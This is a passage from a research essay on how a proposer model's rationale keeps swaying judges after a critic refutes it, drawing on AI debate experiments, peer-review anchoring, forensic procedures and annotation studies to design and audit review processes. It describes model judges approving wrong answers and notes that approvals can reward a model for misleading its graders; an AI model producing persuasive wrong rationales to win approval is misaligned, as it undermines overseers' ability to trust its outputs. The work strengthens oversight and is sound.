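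In one case, a correct refutation failed to stop a gpt-oss judge from approving a wrong program. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved the answer with 99% confidence. The judge never registered the refutation, so this was not continued influence.

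A judge who checks carefully can also be misled by accepting the proposer's rule and testing the answer against it instead of the original problem. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance, and critics can do it too. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the solution consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. A judge in consultancy confirmed the cells that the proposer had already checked and approved the answer, although one of the examples contradicted the rule. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic raised an objection and later dropped it, but the judge tested the objection against the examples and rejected the answer. A critic who also accepted the proposer's rule would not reduce this kind of influence.

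### A near match to the four-group design

Elasky and colleagues' four formats come close to the four groups needed to measure residual influence. The judge saw the answer alone, with a defense, with a critique, or with both plus rebuttals. The proposer's answers were the same in all four. The table shows wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers.

| Pair (stronger model / judge) | Answer only | Answer and defense | Answer and critique | Full debate |
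|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

The Opus pair is the most informative because the defense had a large effect without a critic, raising the share of accepted wrong answers by 11.7 points. With a critic, adding the defense and rebuttals made almost no difference (18.5% compared with 19.2%). The Gemini pair shows the same pattern with a smaller initial effect. For these judges, the rationale seems to have had little influence once a critique was available.

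The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed the opposite pattern. Even with a critique present, the defense and rebuttals raised the share of wrong answers it accepted by 3.8 points. They also lowered the share of correct answers it rejected from 11.4% to 7.5%. The extra text apparently made this judge more willing to approve any answer, not just convincing wrong ones.

These comparisons fall short of a proper test in three ways. The full debate added the defense but also gave the critic more speeches, so the two critic formats differ in more than the rationale. The critic sometimes endorsed the wrong answer, so a better analysis would include only wrong answers that received a sound objection. Most importantly, the judge read the defense and the critique together and gave one verdict. The small difference in the Opus pair shows that a rationale need not sway a judge who has the critique at hand,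 but not what would happen if the judge had approved the answer before seeing the critique.

### The missing comparison

The human experiments by Carro and colleagues have no group that reads only the refutation. In some of their consultancy sessions the consultant defended the true statement, so the judges in those sessions could serve as a rough substitute. Comparing them with the debate group would show how much the false argument lowered accuracy. However, the comparison would include only about 40 people, and a consultant who defends the truth doesn't necessarily answer the particular false argument that the debate group read.

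None of the experiments by Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues varied whether judges read the rationale before, with or after the critique. An experimenter could do this by giving all judges the same wrong answer and sound critique and randomly assigning them to four groups.

| Group | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale first | Read the rationale and rate the answer | Read the critique and rate again |
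| Together | Read the rationale and critique on one page and rate the answer | – |
| Critique first | Read the critique | Read the rationale and rate the answer |
| Critique only | Read the critique and rate the answer | – |

The residual influence is the final rating in the rationale-first group minus the rating in the critique-only group. Comparing the rationale-first group with the group that read both together shows whether reading the rationale early and giving a first rating add to that influence. Half of the rationale-first group would skip the first rating, to separate the effect of reading early from the effect of rating early. If only those who gave a first rating ended higher, they probably anchored on their own verdict. If both halves ended equally high, the more likely cause would be what they took from the rationale.

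If the judge is a model, its first verdict in the rationale-first condition would have to stay in the conversation when the critique arrives, because a model in a fresh run has no earlier verdict to keep or revise. Like a test of considering the opposite, this test would also need correct answers, paired with mistaken critiques, to identify judges that drop their first verdict whenever someone objects.

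## What this means for review processes that add a critique afterwards

A team that adds a critique to its review process has to decide when graders see it, whether the same grader stays on the case, and what graders must do to approve or reject an answer. The experiments on AI critics provide little evidence about these choices because their judges read everything before giving a verdict. There is more direct evidence from scientific peer review, forensic science and data annotation.

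### Reviewers who saw a weak result first

At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores, but most scores stay the same. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers changed the score in about 10% of reviews after the authors replied. One possible reason is that reviewers anchor on their first score.

In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with 108 researchers, nearly all doctoral students. Each spent half an hour reviewing the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites. An animated chart showed the paper's main result. The control group saw the chart working, with the result improving from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw only a frozen first frame, in which the result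 reached 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

Both groups ended up with the same correct information, but only one had first judged a misleading version of the paper. The gap between their final scores is therefore close to residual influence as defined earlier.

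| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, revised score | Working chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| How well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. About a quarter of the original gap remained in the overall score and none in the score for evidence.

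The trial was too small to show that reviewers don't anchor. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected, and the reported variances imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall score from about 0.7 points below the control group to 0.4 above. The frozen chart had initially lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points, so all of that effect could have persisted. The result for the evidence score is more informative because it makes an effect as large as the original one unlikely, though an effect half that size is still plausible.

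The trial also shows that a low revision rate is poor evidence of anchoring. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, yet the group's average ended close to the control group's. When a correction warrants an average change of half a point and reviewers score in whole points, most of them have no reason to change their score.

First impressions could last longer in AI review than with the frozen chart. The chart made the paper look worse but gave reviewers no argument to adopt, and nobody disputed the correction, so they had no reason to doubt it. However, they had already justified each category score in a sentence before the correction, which should have strengthened their first impression if the firefighter experiments are a guide.

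### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic examiners often have to decide whether a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, matches a sample from a suspect. If they study the suspect's print first, they may find features in the smudge that they would not otherwise have seen.

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for preventing bias in forensic comparisons. Examiners analyze the trace alone and record what they see and how sure they are before looking at the suspect's sample. An earlier version let them revise the first analysis freely if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that documentation makes a biased change easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. When an examiner wants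 to reverse a confident judgment, a second examiner could review it blind, or the laboratory could forbid the change.

In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) proposed a version of linear sequential unmasking for expert decisions in general. Experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this direction partly because of an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

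The main support for the procedure is evidence that context biases examiners. The 2015 letter proposes the limits on changes without testing them, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded version at a crime scene.

In AI review, graders would first read the question and its source material, then the answer, and record a judgment with a confidence rating before seeing the rationale and critique. But limits on changing that first judgment would probably do harm. A fingerprint examiner's first look at the trace is often the most objective part of the work, whereas a grader with three minutes for a long story may be little better than guessing, and the critique may contain the best evidence the grader will see. Dror and colleagues' idea of a blind review for reversed confident judgments suits AI review better, because graders can still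 correct their mistakes.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Some review forms let graders approve an answer with one click but require an explanation or a corrected answer if they reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how such a requirement affects people checking AI suggestions. In their experiment, 2,784 online workers looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a suggested greenhouse gas emissions figure for each table was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions but presented them as AI-generated. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong.

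Workers with this extra task marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time spent. The requirement therefore made workers more inclined to approve suggestions, which is a disadvantage if convincing wrong answers are the main worry.

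Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. A simpler option for AI review would be to require a sentence of explanation for either verdict, so that approving takes as much work as rejecting. The drawback is that people who explain evidence may hold on to it more strongly after it is refuted. Graders could reduce this risk by writing the explanation only after reading the critique.

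Two of the experiment's other manipulations had no detectable effect. Workers judged the last seven tables about equally well whether the first three suggestions had all been right or all been wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either, although it was small and few workers could expect to win it.

The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Critiques are probably most useful for this last kind of error, but it is also the kind for which graders are least able to tell a sound critique from a mistaken one.

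Professional graders may behave differently from online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Those where experts did realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. A review team should therefore test its own graders before redesigning its process around results from online workers.

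### Recording a judgment before the rationale

If graders record a judgment before they read the rationale, they have a view of their own to compare with it. The review team can also see how far the rationale moved them, which is impossible if the form records only a final verdict.

Recording a judgment doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In 67 of 560 assessments with the AI, the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues switched from their own earlier estimate to the AI's side of a 25% tumor-cell threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgment in 38. Rosbach and colleagues could count these corrections and errors only because they had the earlier estimates.

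Asking graders for a first rating takes extra time on every answer, and they may anchor on a poor first judgment. It makes most sense when they can check the answer unaided. When they can't, the first rating is mostly a guess, and asking for it could give that guess more weight than it deserves.

### Showing the rationale and critique together

If graders see the critique beside the rationale, they can read each claim together with the objection to it. This gives them less opportunity to accept the argument, add their own reasons for it and commit to a verdict before they read the objections.

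The best support for showing reviewers the critique with the rationale, instead of afterwards, comes from Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Some of the model judges were barely influenced by a defense when they also had a critique, though nobody compared this with reading the two in sequence. The warehouse-fire research gives a reason to expect only a modest gain, because the original claim kept as much influence after an immediate correction as after a later one.

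The critique has to be ready before the grader starts, so the team needs one for every answer, including those that graders would have rejected anyway. Whichever text comes first on the page may also have an advantage. Randomizing the order would keep this from always favoring the rationale, but it wouldn't remove the bias from individual judgments.

### Passing the case to a fresh evaluator

A second evaluator who takes over after the critique has no earlier verdict to defend. If they read the critique before or alongside the rationale, they also won't have been convinced by the rationale first.

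The new evaluator shouldn't know the first verdict. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* is a field study of firearms examiners who checked each other's casework. They disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of conclusions when the check was blind and 12.5% when it was not. This suggests that many checkers who know a colleague's conclusion would have reached a different one on their own. It doesn't prove that blind checks are more accurate, since two people working independently will also disagree because of random error.

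Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners declared that the same gun had fired two cartridges, even though the marks on one had rounded corners and those on the other had square ones. The examiners had concentrated on the few marks that lined up. Colleagues who knew their conclusion then checked the match, which compounded the error, and only an outside expert discovered the mistake.

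Adding a fresh evaluator roughly doubles the labor on each case. The team also needs a rule for resolving disagreements, and letting the two evaluators settle them between themselves may favor rank over accuracy. In the firearms study, the odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners. A team could save money by using fresh evaluators only when the critic objects to an answer that the first grader approved with high confidence.

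### Improving the critique

A critique can answer each claim, which leaves less of the rationale unrefuted, and it can supply the right answer, which gives graders a replacement for the wrong one. The laboratory evidence is stronger for supplying the right answer.

A critique that offers a complete alternative explanation is harder to produce than one that only identifies a flaw, because the critic has to know the right answer. It also gives graders more text to check. If the critic is mistaken, such a critique is more dangerous, because it can be as convincing as the original rationale. Critics should therefore say when they have found a flaw but don't know the right answer.

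### Asking graders to argue the opposite

Asking graders to list reasons the answer might be wrong directs them to evidence the rationale left out. It can also expose support for the answer that they added themselves. In anchoring experiments, listing such reasons partly offset the anchor's effect.

The prompt adds work to each review and could make graders suspicious of correct answers too. Beck and colleagues' results also suggest that if the form shows the prompt only after a grader chooses "approve", approving will take more work than rejecting, and some graders will reject answers to avoid the extra work. The form should ask every grader to argue against the verdict they currently favor.

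### Withholding the rationale

Graders who never read the rationale can't be persuaded by it. Withholding it is the only option that prevents the influence instead of trying to undo it.

The case for withholding is strongest for a model's stated confidence, which can influence a judgment without giving graders anything to check. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which people compared the face of an unknown offender with three possible matches. The researchers gave each match a random similarity score and attributed it to facial recognition software. People judged faces with higher scores to look more like the offender, and 74% identified one of the three as the offender, although all were presumably innocent.

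A full rationale is harder to leave out. It can point graders to the right passage or show how a calculation works, and in a proof it is most of the answer. It also helps graders reject mistaken critiques of correct answers. If a critique quotes the rationale at length, graders will read much of it even when the rationale itself is left out.

### When the critique is wrong

A mistaken critique can be effective for the same reasons as a sound one. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research on fingerprint examiners who had previously decided that prints matched. After learning of a supposedly mistaken match in an earlier evaluation, they were likely to change their decision to "no match" or "cannot decide", even though this information was irrelevant to the prints themselves.

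General suspicion has a similar drawback. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers with negative attitudes toward AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Suspicion helped because more than half of the suggestions that counted toward accuracy were wrong. It would help less in a review process where most answers are right.

A hypothetical example shows how these errors trade off. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, all with convincing rationales, and 200 of the answers are wrong. A critic finds the error in 160 of the wrong answers and misses it in 40. The critic also reports a nonexistent flaw in 80 of the 800 right answers. The table compares three orders of presentation. Its error rates are made up and assume that graders are more inclined to approve an answer if they read the rationale early.

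| Type of answer (all figures invented) | Critique only | Both together | Rationale, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 wrong, critic finds the error | 8 approved (5%) | 16 approved (10%) | 24 approved (15%) |
| 40 wrong, critic misses the error | 30 approved (75%) | 36 approved (90%) | 36 approved (90%) |
| **Wrong approvals** | **38** | **52** | **60** |
| 80 right, critic invents a flaw | 56 rejected (70%) | 32 rejected (40%) | 24 rejected (30%) |
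| 720 right, critic finds no flaw | 36 rejected (5%) | 18 rejected (2.5%) | 18 rejected (2.5%) |
| **Wrong rejections** | **92** | **50** | **42** |
| **All errors** | **130** | **102** | **102** |

Showing the rationale and the critique together produces as many errors as showing the rationale first, but eight of them are wrong rejections instead of wrong approvals. The change is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection, which is plausible when approvals reward a model for misleading its graders.

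Withholding the rationale is harder to justify. Compared with showing the rationale and critique together, it prevents 14 wrong approvals but causes 42 more wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than three times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If the critic invented flaws in only 2% of right answers instead of 10%, that threshold would fall to about 1.7 times. A team can therefore withhold rationales more safely if its critic rarely raises false alarms.

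In this example, improving the critic would also help more than changing the order in which graders see the texts. When graders see both texts together, 36 of the 52 wrong approvals are errors that the critic missed. If the critic caught half of the errors it now misses, wrong approvals would fall from 52 to 36. That drop of 16 is twice the gain from showing both texts together instead of showing the rationale first.

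### Auditing a review process

A review team can replace these made-up percentages with its own by running an experiment on answers it already knows to be right or wrong. It needs only three of the conditions proposed earlier for testing judges: critique only, rationale and critique together, and rationale followed by critique. Every item should appear in all three conditions, with different graders randomly assigned to each so that no grader sees the same item twice.

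The items need to include both right answers with mistaken critiques and wrong answers with sound ones, and the team should report error rates for each type separately.

Graders shouldn't be able to recognize the test items, because they may take more care with them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how a Houston laboratory disguises test samples as police evidence. Staff enter a case into the police evidence system, put a police barcode on each item and arrange for an officer to request the analysis, because analysts could see who requested it. The laboratory later got software that hides the tests from everyone outside its quality division.

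Forensic programs of this kind can be very small. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report 21 tests that the Dutch police submitted to a forensic institute as real cases. The tests produced 53 conclusions. With 53 independent judgments, an observed error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal a serious problem but far too small to compare orders of presentation.

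Suppose that graders wrongly approve 15% of refuted answers when they read the rationale first and 10% when they read both texts together, as in the invented example. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 682$$

judgments. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 per group is a sensible target, or 2,070 for all three groups. Larger differences need far fewer. Detecting 15% against 5%, the gap between rationale-first and critique-only in the example, takes about 140 per group. A team that wants to test all three pairs of conditions and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% should increase the 690 by about a third.

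These figures count only wrong answers with a sound critique. In the invented example, 16% of answers are of this kind, so the team would have to grade about 13,000 ordinary answers to collect 2,070 of them. Choosing items in advance would take much less grading. Right answers with mistaken critiques need a separate sample. Detecting the example's difference between 40% and 30% wrong rejections would take about 360 judgments per group.

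The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent. They aren't if one lenient grader supplies 50 of them, or if many graders judge the same unusually deceptive answer. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect. If each grader supplies $m$ judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same grader is $\rho$, the design effect is approximately

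$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 judgments per grader and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the target from 690 to about 1,350. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of the same kind of table, which would raise the target to about 860. Giving every grader some items in each condition reduces the problem, because differences in leniency then affect all conditions alike. But graders who have just read several damning critiques may become more suspicious of the next rationale, so the team should mix the conditions in random order.

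An audit of this size would also be useful if it found no difference. With 690 independent judgments per group and error rates near 12%, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the team could rule out a large effect of presentation order. If showing the rationale first produces more wrong approvals than showing both together, the team should change the order. If the two give similar results but both do worse than showing only the critique, changing the order won't help. The team would then have to improve its critiques, or withhold rationales and accept more wrong rejections.
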